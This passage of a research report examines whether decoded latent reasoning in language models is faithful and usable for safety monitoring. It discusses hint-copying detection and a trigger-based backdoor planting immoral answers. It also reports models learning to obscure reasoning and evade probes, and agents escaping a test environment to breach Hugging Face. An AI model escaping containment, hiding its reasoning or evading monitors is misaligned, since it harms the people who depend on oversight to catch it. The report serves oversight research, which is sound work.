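4. It works backward from the answer and keeps the steps that lead to it.

In one of their problems, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the number of medals given out is ten times their combined total. In the Llama version of CODI, the top decoded result for vector 2 is 17. Two candidate steps give 17: the correct one, 22 − 5, and an accidental one, 5 + 22 − 10.

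| Change to the question | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | 22 − 5 predicts | Top number in vector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The accidental step passes one of its three tests. The correct step passes all three of its own tests, and the last of these changes 22 to 21. The next step, 22 + 17 = 39, also passes three tests, and the final step, 39 × 10 = 390, passes two. The whole solution therefore counts as verified if each step must pass one or two tests, but not if each must pass three.

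Coconut on GPT-2 gave the best results. Among the problems it answered correctly, the method found and verified a complete solution for 93% when each step needed one pass, 84% when it needed two and 67% when it needed three. The 93% is generous, since a step like 5 + 22 − 10 would be accepted. The 67% is probably too low, because a sound step fails when the model makes an arithmetic mistake on the changed question, as it sometimes does.

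For wrong answers, the share was up to 62 points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it goes wrong, so a missing solution is a warning sign. Coconut's figures were up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2, while CODI's differed by at most 8 points.

Ali's problem also shows a limit of the assembled solution, which gives 17, then 39, then 390. The number 39 is already at the top of vector 1, before 17 appears in vector 2. The program drops this early 39 because it finds no candidate step that produces it, and uses the 39 in vector 4 instead. The model may have worked out the combined total directly from the question, in which case the order of the assembled solution isn't the order of the calculation.

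When the 5 became a 6, the combined total should have been 38, but the readout of vector 4 had 40 first and 38 second, and the model answered 400. This makes the readout look more trustworthy, because it contained the model's mistake, which a decoder that just wrote the standard solution would have missed.

Forward chaining changes the question without editing the latent steps. It shows that a decoded number depends on the question in the way the step predicts, which is a finer form of specificity. But a number that the model calculated and then ignored would also pass this test.

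The method also needs problems in which every number is a single token and different from the others, and every step uses one of a few known operations and depends on a number in the question. Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems qualified. Reasoning whose steps are sentences would not qualify.

### The same patterns without the mechanism

Aswal and colleagues asked whether decodable numbers show that a model reasons by feeding its hidden states back in. Their main control is a filler model, which follows Coconut's staged training but has learned filler tokens at the latent positions. These tokens are the same for every question, and no hidden states are fed back. Another control is a Coconut model whose training stages they partly shuffled. The last two controls, a GPT-2 that writes out its reasoning and the original GPT-2, had no latent training and only had to process extra positions before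 answering.

On arithmetic, the filler model's hidden states matched intermediate results of the written solution more often than CODI's did, although the filler model solved far fewer problems (26.4% against 41.8%). In the model that writes its reasoning, vectors with results also alternated with vectors without them, a pattern that earlier work had treated as typical of CODI. The original GPT-2 showed almost none of this.

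Readability also did not predict how much a model depended on its latent positions. When Aswal and colleagues removed these positions from the GPT-2 models, the filler model lost 5 points and CODI lost 16. On Llama, the two lost about the same, 23 and 21 points.

The numbers could still be useful, because the filler model can calculate at its filler positions and later positions can draw on the hidden states there. A 30 that appears at a filler token could be an intermediate result that the model needs.

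The controls suggest that a model trained on written solutions produces their intermediate results at almost any position after the question, including positions not used in training. It is therefore worth also running the logit lens on a model of the same kind without latent feedback, since only the difference between the two readouts could count as evidence about the latent steps.

Aswal and colleagues also checked whether the first vector matches the first written step, the second vector the second step, and so on. The match got sharply worse with depth in every model. This measure penalizes CODI for tending to put its results in every other vector, but a reader who expects one vector per step will often be wrong.

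### Sufficiency: putting the readout back in

A researcher can score the sufficiency test by the share of the latent steps' contribution that the readout keeps:

share kept = (accuracy with readout − accuracy without latent steps) / (accuracy with latent steps − accuracy without)

Suppose a model scores 56% with its latent steps, 30% without them and 50% with the readout. The readout keeps 20 of the 26 points gained from the latent steps, or 77%. The same calculation with text decoded from another problem should give a share near zero. If that text does nearly as well, the model benefits from having extra positions, or text of a familiar form, rather than from the readout's content.

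The test has two complications. The model still has the question and may solve the problem without the readout. Also, a model such as Coconut has only ever received hidden states at its latent positions, so token embeddings might confuse it even if they contain the right numbers, and an accurate readout could fail the test. Designs whose latent steps lie close to tokens avoid much of this second problem. The agent in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* can be tested literally because each latent step has a nearest token that can replace it.

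Cywinski and colleagues dealt with both complications in their study of CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. They wrote 20 problem templates that need three calculations and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The calculations are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens shows the first result in the third latent vector and the second in the fifth. Dilgren and Wiegreffe number these vectors 2 and 4, and 17 and 39 appeared in the same places in the Ali problem.

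To stop the model from solving the problem from the question, they averaged its internal activations on the question over 50 versions with different numbers. This kept the structure of the problem but blurred the 3, the 5 and the 2. The model then almost never answered correctly. They next put back latent vectors of three kinds:

- The problem's own latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with a baseline of 55%.
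- Vectors averaged over other problems with the same two intermediate results also brought it back to about 20%.
- Vectors averaged over problems with different intermediate results didn't help.

Averaging removes most of what is specific to the other problems, so the averaged vectors in effect express the readout "8, 16" as inputs the model is used to. They did as well as the original vectors, so for these problems the two numbers are about all that matters in the latent steps. By the formula above, with the blurred question as the starting point, the share kept is close to 100%.

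The gap between 20% and 55% also matters because the last step, 8 + 16, needs only the two numbers in the vectors. A model could have done it from its latent steps alone, but in most cases this one still needed the numbers in the question. Cywinski and colleagues found separately that the model partly works out the intermediate results, and even the answer, while it reads the question. The readout can therefore describe the latent steps completely and still leave out part of how the model reached its answer.

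### Causality: changing a number and predicting the answer

Cywinski and colleagues also edited the latent steps directly, leaving the question unchanged. They replaced one vector at a time with an average from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate result. When they had a different one, accuracy fell notably, but only at the third and fifth vectors. This comparison is well controlled because both edits insert an average from other problems and differ only in the intermediate result.

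A fall in accuracy shows that the edit did damage. For the stronger test, they replaced the fifth vector with an average that represents a chosen number and calculated the answer the model should then give. For example, if the team's 16 becomes 12, the model should answer 8 + 12 = 20 instead of 24.

The model gave the predicted answer much more often with the edit than without it or with a random vector in the fifth position. The effect held when the average came from other templates, so the number carries over from one story to another. Cywinski and colleagues add that the rate is still not very high. They changed one vector while the question still pointed to 24, and the model's answer apparently depends on both.

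This is the best evidence so far that a readout of latent steps can be causal in this report's sense, but it covers only one small model, two numbers and problems with a fixed structure. The work was a short research sprint that the team decided not to continue.

Aswal and colleagues tested whether the latent steps matter as a whole. They ran a model on one problem, then on a second problem with a different answer, and during the second run they put in the hidden states from the first at chosen positions. They scored the result by how far the output returned to that of the first problem:

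recovery = 1 − KL(first output ‖ patched output) / KL(first output ‖ second output)

A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. With GPT-2 on arithmetic, restoring all the latent positions together gave the strongest recovery for both Coconut and CODI, even though the question belonged to the other problem. On Llama, this held only for CODI, while the effect for Coconut was negligible. On the logic puzzles, the effect was close to zero. These results agree with those from forward chaining, where CODI's readouts held up on Llama but Coconut's didn't.

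They also looked for the directions in each latent vector that influence the answer. For CODI on GPT-2, an average of about 36 out of 768 directions affect the loss most. Removing them lowered accuracy on arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. A logit-lens list comes from the whole vector, so some of its tokens may reflect directions that hardly affect the answer.

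When they instead amplified these directions, up to a hundredfold, the answers changed often, but on arithmetic random directions changed them about as often. A large enough edit in any direction will break a calculation, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the model used the decoded text unless a random edit of the same size is tested for comparison.

### Steering the answer without reading anything

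Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, draw stronger conclusions from similar edits. They applied Coconut and CODI to models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and report that latent vectors are compressed but faithful versions of the written steps. The table gives their main results, with the change in the natural logarithm of the target answer's probability in the last column.

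| Edit | Answers that changed | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early vector toward one that supports the answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early vector one step in the direction that makes the correct answer likelier | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Swap in another problem's latent vectors | 2.5% | −0.05 |
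| Swap in another problem's written reasoning | 95.0% | −4.51 |

With no latent vectors at all, the models gave the same answer 89.3% of the time, which weakens Chang and colleagues' reading of the first two rows as a sign that early vectors are critical. The swaps are stronger evidence against that reading. Swapping in another problem's latent vectors changed one answer in forty, while swapping in another problem's written reasoning changed nearly every answer, as it should if the model uses what is written.

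They nevertheless describe the swap as a transfer of the reasoning plan, because 48.3% of the swaps moved the model toward the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. But if a small shift can only go toward that answer or away from it, about half would go toward it by chance. The probability also fell by only about 5% on average.

The two targeted edits did have an effect, with a single step making the target answer about 2.8 times as likely on average. But the direction of that step came from the correct answer. Nobody decoded a number, changed it and predicted the result, so the edits show that the vectors can steer the model but don't test whether a readout of them is accurate. Chang and colleagues don't report random edits of the same size, and the amplification results above show why they would be needed.

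Their other evidence is correlational. They trained a linear map that turns a latent vector into the hidden state at the end of the matching written step, and its output was closer to the target than the unmapped vector was, by 0.61 in cosine similarity. They did not compare it with a map applied to another problem's vectors. If hidden states at the ends of reasoning steps resemble each other across problems, a map could score well by learning what they have in common. The logit lens put a correct token first in 38% of cases.

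They also applied these edits while the model was answering, which raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points on mathematics and commonsense questions. They count these gains as support for their interpretation. Many kinds of adjustment could produce gains that small, and none of them depends on a person being able to read the vectors.

Larger models may get more of the answer directly from the question, which would explain why the latent vectors matter so little here and so much for CODI on a small model. Chang and colleagues report one set of figures for their edits across all models and methods, so it's hard to say whether Coconut is mostly responsible.

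### Criteria that leave readability out

In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Seddik and Fard (2026) turn the claims that designers of latent reasoning make for it into four formal criteria. They deliberately leave out readability because they consider it a property of the observer, not of the vector, and they note that the best possible latent step might be opaque to people. Their running example is a model that answers the question "Is 13 prime, and why?"

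- Causality requires that the model continue in the same way whether it has the written reasoning or the latent vectors in its place.
- Minimality requires the vectors to drop whatever the answer doesn't need. If a sentence about *Hamlet* comes before the question, the vectors should contain nothing about it.
- Separability requires different answers to have distinguishable vectors. "Is 14 prime?" differs from the original question by one token, but its vectors must be clearly different.
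- Stability requires two answers with the same meaning to have the same vectors. If the model would sometimes say yes and sometimes no, the vectors should reflect both.

They prove that none of the four criteria follows from the other three, and that under certain conditions the four together are equivalent to their definition of a valid latent step.

Their causality is close to what this report calls sufficiency, though it applies to the vectors and not to a readout. The measure has the same form as the share kept in the sufficiency test, with the distance between predictions in place of accuracy:

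R = 1 − KL(with latent vectors) / KL(with nothing)

Each KL term measures how far the model's predictions for the rest of its output differ from those it makes with the written reasoning in place. R is 1 if the vectors replace the written reasoning perfectly and 0 if they are no better than leaving it out. The two controls are a random vector and the latent vectors of another question from the same task. The second control repeats the specificity test, which detects vectors that carry only information about the type of task.

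Seddik and Fard applied the criteria to three methods that need no training (Soft Thinking, Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise, and feeding back the raw hidden state) on five models and 23 reasoning tasks. All three failed all four criteria. Their vectors recovered little of the written reasoning, and vectors from another question recovered about as much. A log of soft tokens from a method that needs no training may therefore be easy to read yet contain little of the reasoning it replaces.

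The trained methods did better on school mathematics. CODI and SIM-CoT met every criterion except minimality on both Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-2. CoLaR, which trains latent steps to represent a compressed version of the written chain, failed both minimality and causality. On every measure, low scores were associated with wrong answers.

SIM-CoT differs from CODI mainly in its decoder loss, so comparing them helps in choosing a design. Adding this loss lowered the causality score and left the other three scores almost unchanged. Training a decoder alongside the model lets people read whole equations, but by the causality measure it made the latent steps slightly worse substitutes for the written reasoning.

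CODI's pass doesn't show that its readouts are complete, because the vectors may replace the written reasoning well even if the logit lens shows only part of what they contain. A researcher could test a readout with the same formula by replacing the latent vectors with the embeddings of the decoded text. An R close to that of the vectors would mean that the text kept nearly everything the model used from them. Since R compares whole predictions, it would also detect losses too small to change an answer.

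The measures are proxies for the formal definitions, which nobody can compute exactly on a real model. They cover only released versions of three trained methods. Seddik and Fard have no measure yet for the requirement that different wordings lead to the same vectors.

### Legibility that comes from written solutions

All the readable models here, including Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT, learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may be an artefact of this training, and that the logit lens may not work on models with a weaker link to language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Cywinski and colleagues expect the same problem with models that learn only from rewards, without a teacher that produces text.

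The controls from Aswal and colleagues support this explanation. Training on written solutions was enough for intermediate results to appear, with or without latent steps, and the original GPT-2, which had no such training, showed almost none. But that model solved only 1.4% of the problems, so it may not have computed any intermediate results. A better control would be a latent model trained only on answers and about as accurate as CODI.

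The shuffled version of Coconut suggests that legibility can disappear with a small change to training. On Llama, partly shuffling the training stages raised arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 51.7%, but the logit lens then showed fewer intermediate results than in an untrained model. The shuffled model's accuracy fell only about two points when Aswal and colleagues removed its latent steps, so it probably did most of its reasoning elsewhere, and its latent vectors may have contained little to read.

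## Monitoring behaviour through decoded latent steps

The tests so far check whether a readout describes the calculation behind an answer. A safety monitor instead has to detect behaviour that the model's output doesn't reveal, such as copying a leaked answer. One telltale inconsistency in a readout can expose this even if the readout misses half of the calculation, but a readout that shows the standard solution whatever the model did is useless for monitoring, however complete it looks. The few experiments on such monitoring used small models, and their best detectors mostly used internal vectors instead of text.

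### Detecting reliance on a hint

Ferreira and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One answers at once, one writes out its reasoning, one uses CODI's latent steps, and one uses SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder to CODI. They asked each model the same question twice, once with a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and once without it. A model counts as relying on the hint if it gives the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor sees only the response to the hinted question and has to predict whether the model relied on the hint.

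The hint is always the correct answer, so a model that answers 1020 may have calculated it or copied it. A wrong hint would make the task too easy. These models rarely reach a particular wrong answer on their own (less than 1% of the time in arithmetic), so repeating it would show that they used the hint.

Under this choice, a model counts as relying on a correct hint exactly when it would have got the question wrong without the hint. A monitor can therefore score well by judging how hard the question is for the model, without finding any sign of copying.

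The released CODI and SIM-CoT models didn't use the hints in arithmetic. Correct hints even lowered their accuracy from about 56% to about 30%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all four versions on examples with hints. After that, every version answered more than 93% of the hinted questions correctly, while accuracy without hints changed by at most 2.4 points. The researchers saved copies of each model as its reliance on hints grew, so the results cover weak and strong reliance.

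The main monitors are classifiers that Ferreira and colleagues trained on labelled examples. Some are language models that read the question, the model's answer and any available reasoning text. For the latent models, this text is either the logit lens's top ten tokens for each latent step or the output of SIM-CoT's decoder. Other monitors are activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal vectors, in this case those at the answer.

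The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random hint-reliant response above a random response that doesn't rely on the hint. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The monitors were trained on questions from GSM8K (arithmetic) and ECQA (commonsense questions). SVAMP and SIQA are similar datasets not used in training. The GSM8K and ECQA figures come from subtracting the reported changes from the SVAMP and SIQA scores.

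| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP (new) | ECQA | SIQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Logit-lens text and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
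| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit-lens text and answer | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder text and answer | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The useful comparison is between a monitor that has the readout and one that has only the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers report the equivalent difference in score for written reasoning, which they call uplift. On GSM8K, the logit-lens text adds 0.08 to the score for both latent models, bringing them close to the score for written reasoning. SIM-CoT's decoder text adds only 0.02, although the decoder writes whole equations. On ECQA, neither readout adds a useful amount.

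Monitors given only the question and the answer score 0.81 or more on GSM8K. Neither text shows any trace of copying, so these scores probably reflect how hard the question is.

The logit-lens result also shows less about legibility than it seems to, because a classifier trained on labelled examples may use patterns in the token lists that no person would notice. For written reasoning, Ferreira and colleagues also tried an ordinary language model, Qwen3-14B, with instructions but no training examples, and it scored 0.88 on GSM8K. They didn't test it on the text from the latent models, so we don't know whether an untrained reader would catch anything there.

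### Why arithmetic gives the model away

When a model copies the hint in an arithmetic problem, its answer often contradicts its written reasoning. For example, one response calculates 20 − 4 = 16 and 16 / 20 × 100 = 80, then answers 60. Ferreira and colleagues found that the answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79% of responses that relied on the hint and 4% of the others.

For the commonsense questions, the rates at which the reasoning never mentions the chosen option were 0.26 and 0.07. In one such case, the model reasons that a comforter belongs in a bedroom and then chooses the living room. More often, it writes plausible support for whichever option the hint suggests, because several lines of reasoning could justify an answer. When Ferreira and colleagues forced a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in hint-reliant responses with reasoning from random examples, the monitor's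 AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

The logit lens probably helps in arithmetic for the same reason, since it often shows numbers from the correct calculation that don't lead to the answer. It reveals much less on commonsense questions, where the most frequent tokens were words such as "typically", "especially" and "generally" for CODI, and mostly fragments of one or two letters for SIM-CoT.

SIM-CoT's decoder failed completely on these questions. When asked where the United States keeps its strategic gold reserve, the model answered Fort Knox, which was also the hint. The decoder rendered the first three latent steps as "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" and the other three as a close variant. It produced nearly the same sentences for a question about where to find a snake on a mountain.

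One likely cause is the small training set, which had 7,598 commonsense questions compared with about 386,000 arithmetic problems. The task also required little latent reasoning. Before the hint training, the version with no reasoning scored 68.3% on ECQA, higher than any version that reasoned.

On arithmetic the decoder's text at least looks like a solution. In one problem, 4 students at a party drank 1.5 quarts of tea each, 16 students drank 2 quarts each, and 10 quarts were left. The question asks how many gallons there were at the start. The decoder correctly writes 16 × 2 = 32 and 6 + 32 = 38. The next steps should be 38 + 10 = 48 and 48 / 4 = 12, but it writes 10 + 8 = 18, then 10 + 12 = 22 twice, then 12 + 8 = 20. The model answered 12, the number given in the hint. The break in the decoded steps isn't enough to show that the model copied the hint, because the decoder often repeats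 itself or wanders.

### Activation probes and unfamiliar questions

The activation probes scored at least 0.90 on GSM8K for every version of the model, so reliance on the hint is detectable when the model produces its answer, however it reasoned. The probes depend mostly on the answer token. When Ferreira and colleagues restricted the monitors to the reasoning positions on GSM8K, a probe of the latent vectors outperformed a monitor that read the vectors' logit-lens text. For the model that writes its reasoning, the text monitor mostly outperformed the probe. So the latent vectors contain information about reliance on the hint that the logit lens doesn't turn into words.

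On new arithmetic problems, most monitors lost 0.10 or less. On new commonsense questions, every trained monitor of the latent models, CODI and SIM-CoT, lost between 0.14 and 0.25, while the monitors of the other two versions lost at most 0.06. The probe for SIM-CoT fell to 0.53, close to chance.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model writes its reasoning. That fits the results on familiar questions, but the drop on SIQA suggests that the form of reasoning also affects whether a monitor still works when the questions change.

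These results cover one small model, one kind of hint, and a behaviour that the researchers deliberately trained into the model. A model that developed the same behaviour on its own might show it differently.

### Probing for a planted motive

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, used probes on something closer to concealed intent. He trained GPT-2 with Coconut's method on 10,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning written by GPT-4o. Two new tokens served as triggers. The arming trigger was paired with immoral reasoning and a harmless answer. The release trigger made the model give the immoral answer, but only if the arming trigger was also present.

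| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in the training examples | Share of training examples | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 40% | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 20% | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 20% | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 20% | 12.4% |

In the second row, the answers look nearly as harmless as in the first, so a monitor that reads only answers would detect almost nothing. Ramjee trained one linear probe for each of the six latent steps to separate prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. He then tested whether the probes could separate prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with neither. The probe for the first latent step was right 89.4% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.951. Accuracy fell at every later step and reached 58.3% at the sixth, where chance is 50%.

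Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something harmful early and then suppressing it. He also plotted the latent vectors of a few examples. With the arming trigger alone, the vectors start near those of the model about to give an immoral answer and drift toward those of the harmless model.

A simpler explanation that fits equally well is that the probe detects the arming trigger, which is in the prompt of every positive example in both training and testing. The first latent vector comes directly from reading the prompt, so the trace would be strongest there and weaker later. Ramjee's design prevents the probe from relying on the release trigger but has no equivalent safeguard for the arming trigger. Adding a third meaningless token that appears in training only with moral reasoning would provide one. If the probe also flagged that token, it would be detecting unusual prompts rather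 than motives.

The experiment also leaves open whether the model reasons immorally when only the arming trigger is present. Ramjee defines the armed state by what happens when he adds the release trigger. A model could meet that definition by storing only the fact that the arming trigger appeared, with no harmful plan in its latent steps. He lists the planted behaviour and the tiny model among his caveats. He never decodes the latent steps into text, so the experiment can't show whether a readout would have exposed what the probes detected.

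### Whether latent reasoning helps or hurts oversight

Some people interested in AI safety think latent reasoning could make models easier to monitor. They expect written reasoning to become less informative as models improve, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, and training that shapes one will also shape the other. Latent steps look very different from ordinary output, so this spillover might affect them less. When a single latent vector replaces a whole sentence, an interpretability tool could also examine that vector instead of tracing how dozens of tokens influence one another.

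The idea of one thought per vector doesn't fit the small models tested so far, whose vectors often don't line up with the written steps. Nobody has tested the claim about spillover. Probes work about as well on a model that writes its reasoning (0.91 on GSM8K) as on the latent models (0.90), so a developer doesn't need latent steps to use them.

The first argument against is that written reasoning already works as a safeguard. Korbak and colleagues admit that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour, but they recommend that developers consider how their design decisions affect how well it can be monitored. The main advantage of written reasoning over a probe is that a reader can notice behaviour nobody thought to look for. Probes like those above need labelled examples first, and the researchers had defined hint-reliance in advance.

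The main practical evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught this if it had been running. The company later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But that system starts with activation probes, and other models review the reasoning and tool use only afterwards, so the replay doesn't show how much the text contributed.

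Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI hasn't said how many records this comparison included or why the monitor got worse. The institute notes that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other tests, reading the reasoning revealed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the actions.

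A decoder trained on correct solutions tends to produce plausible text that could lead a monitor to ignore a suspicious action. A monitor can perform worse with the decoded text than without it, so a developer has to measure the effect with the monitor that will read the text.

Critics also worry that partial readability could do harm by making latent reasoning look acceptable to laboratories that would otherwise have avoided it. Current evidence gives this worry some support. The best readout in Ferreira's study nearly matches written reasoning on arithmetic, but only with a trained classifier, and it adds nothing on commonsense questions.

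Keeping the reasoning readable can take extra computation, which matters to anyone who wants latent reasoning mainly to save computation. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long written chain of reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation, so a developer can sometimes get more legible reasoning by running more forward passes.

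### Training pressure on a readout

Optimisation pressure is the tendency of training to change whatever a reward or loss depends on, including things its designers wanted only to observe. If training penalises a model for writing about a forbidden shortcut, the model may stop writing about it but keep taking it. Davies and Bearman list this among the threats to monitoring written reasoning. The same could happen to a readout, since penalising what the decoder writes could change the vectors without changing the behaviour.

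No experiment here tests readable latent steps under that kind of training pressure. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether latent vectors would still reveal reliance on hints after reinforcement learning. They cite earlier work in which training against a monitor led models to obscure their written reasoning, and other work in which models learned to evade probes of their internal vectors. So neither reading the text nor probing the vectors can be assumed reliable once the results are used in training.

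Designs that train for readability already apply a milder pressure. SIM-CoT's decoder loss and DLR's reward for useful text both favour text that leads to the right answer, whether or not the model reached it that way. In Ferreira's study, the decoder loss stayed on while the models learned to rely on hints. If the target steps were still the standard solutions, the decoder was learning to write plausible arithmetic for answers the model had copied. This could partly explain why its text was a poorer guide than the logit lens, which needs no training.

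Ferreira and colleagues suggest reserving some latent positions and training them directly to reveal the behaviour of interest. A monitor could then check those positions. But this training would act on the same vectors the monitor relies on, so a developer would need a second check that is not part of the training loss.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect warning signs in ordinary models: how much they can solve without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning looks like. The first ability improves as models get better at predicting text in pretraining, and with some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written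 reasoning as they become more intelligent. Inc. Russia notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

Davies and Bearman ask for tests of the faithfulness of written reasoning both before and after the later stages of training. A developer with a readable latent design can run the same comparison on the readout, which would show whether reinforcement learning had broken the link between the text and the vectors while answers kept getting more accurate.

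### What laboratories said in late 2026

Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclosed up to mid-October 2026 and found no confirmed case of a leading model that reasons in latent steps. All three companies publish evidence on how well monitors can read their models' written reasoning. By Davies and Bearman's standard, the companies fully report how much reading it helps monitors, but only partly report its legibility, its faithfulness, how many harmful actions escape the monitor, and how much access outsiders get.

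The trend in those reports is downward, though not equally for every company:

- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes nearly 30 pages to monitorability. It reports "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models, and Astra can do far more tasks without writing any reasoning.
- Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models but says its reasoning is still legible and shows no spontaneous attempts to hide anything.
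- Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful Mythos models.

OpenAI's models quickly became better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026 the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control than its predecessors. In November, according to the next system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Google DeepMind found no increase in control from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning.

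Of these companies, OpenAI has reportedly come closest to latent reasoning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a news report that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces each token. Such a model still writes out its reasoning but depends less on doing so. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" and didn't deny the use of recurrence.

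Depth is also a useful measure of latent reasoning. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, want developers to report opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without an interpretable step. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so a version that writes its reasoning can go through at most 16 layers before it has to produce a word. CODI's six latent steps link seven forward passes, or 7 × 16 = 112 layers, between the question and the first written word. This sevenfold increase is far more than the doubling that Pachocki gives as an upper limit for Astra. A readout would lower the figure only if its text counted as an interpretable step, which would require it to pass the tests of sufficiency and causality.

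Outsiders have little chance of checking any of this. Davies and Bearman say that the first outward sign of a move to latent reasoning would be that readable reasoning disappears from the interfaces developers offer to trusted partners. This sign would be absent with a model that has recurrent depth, because it still produces text. They therefore ask developers to share raw reasoning and architectural details with qualified evaluators. Developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in a pilot assessment. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of leaks.
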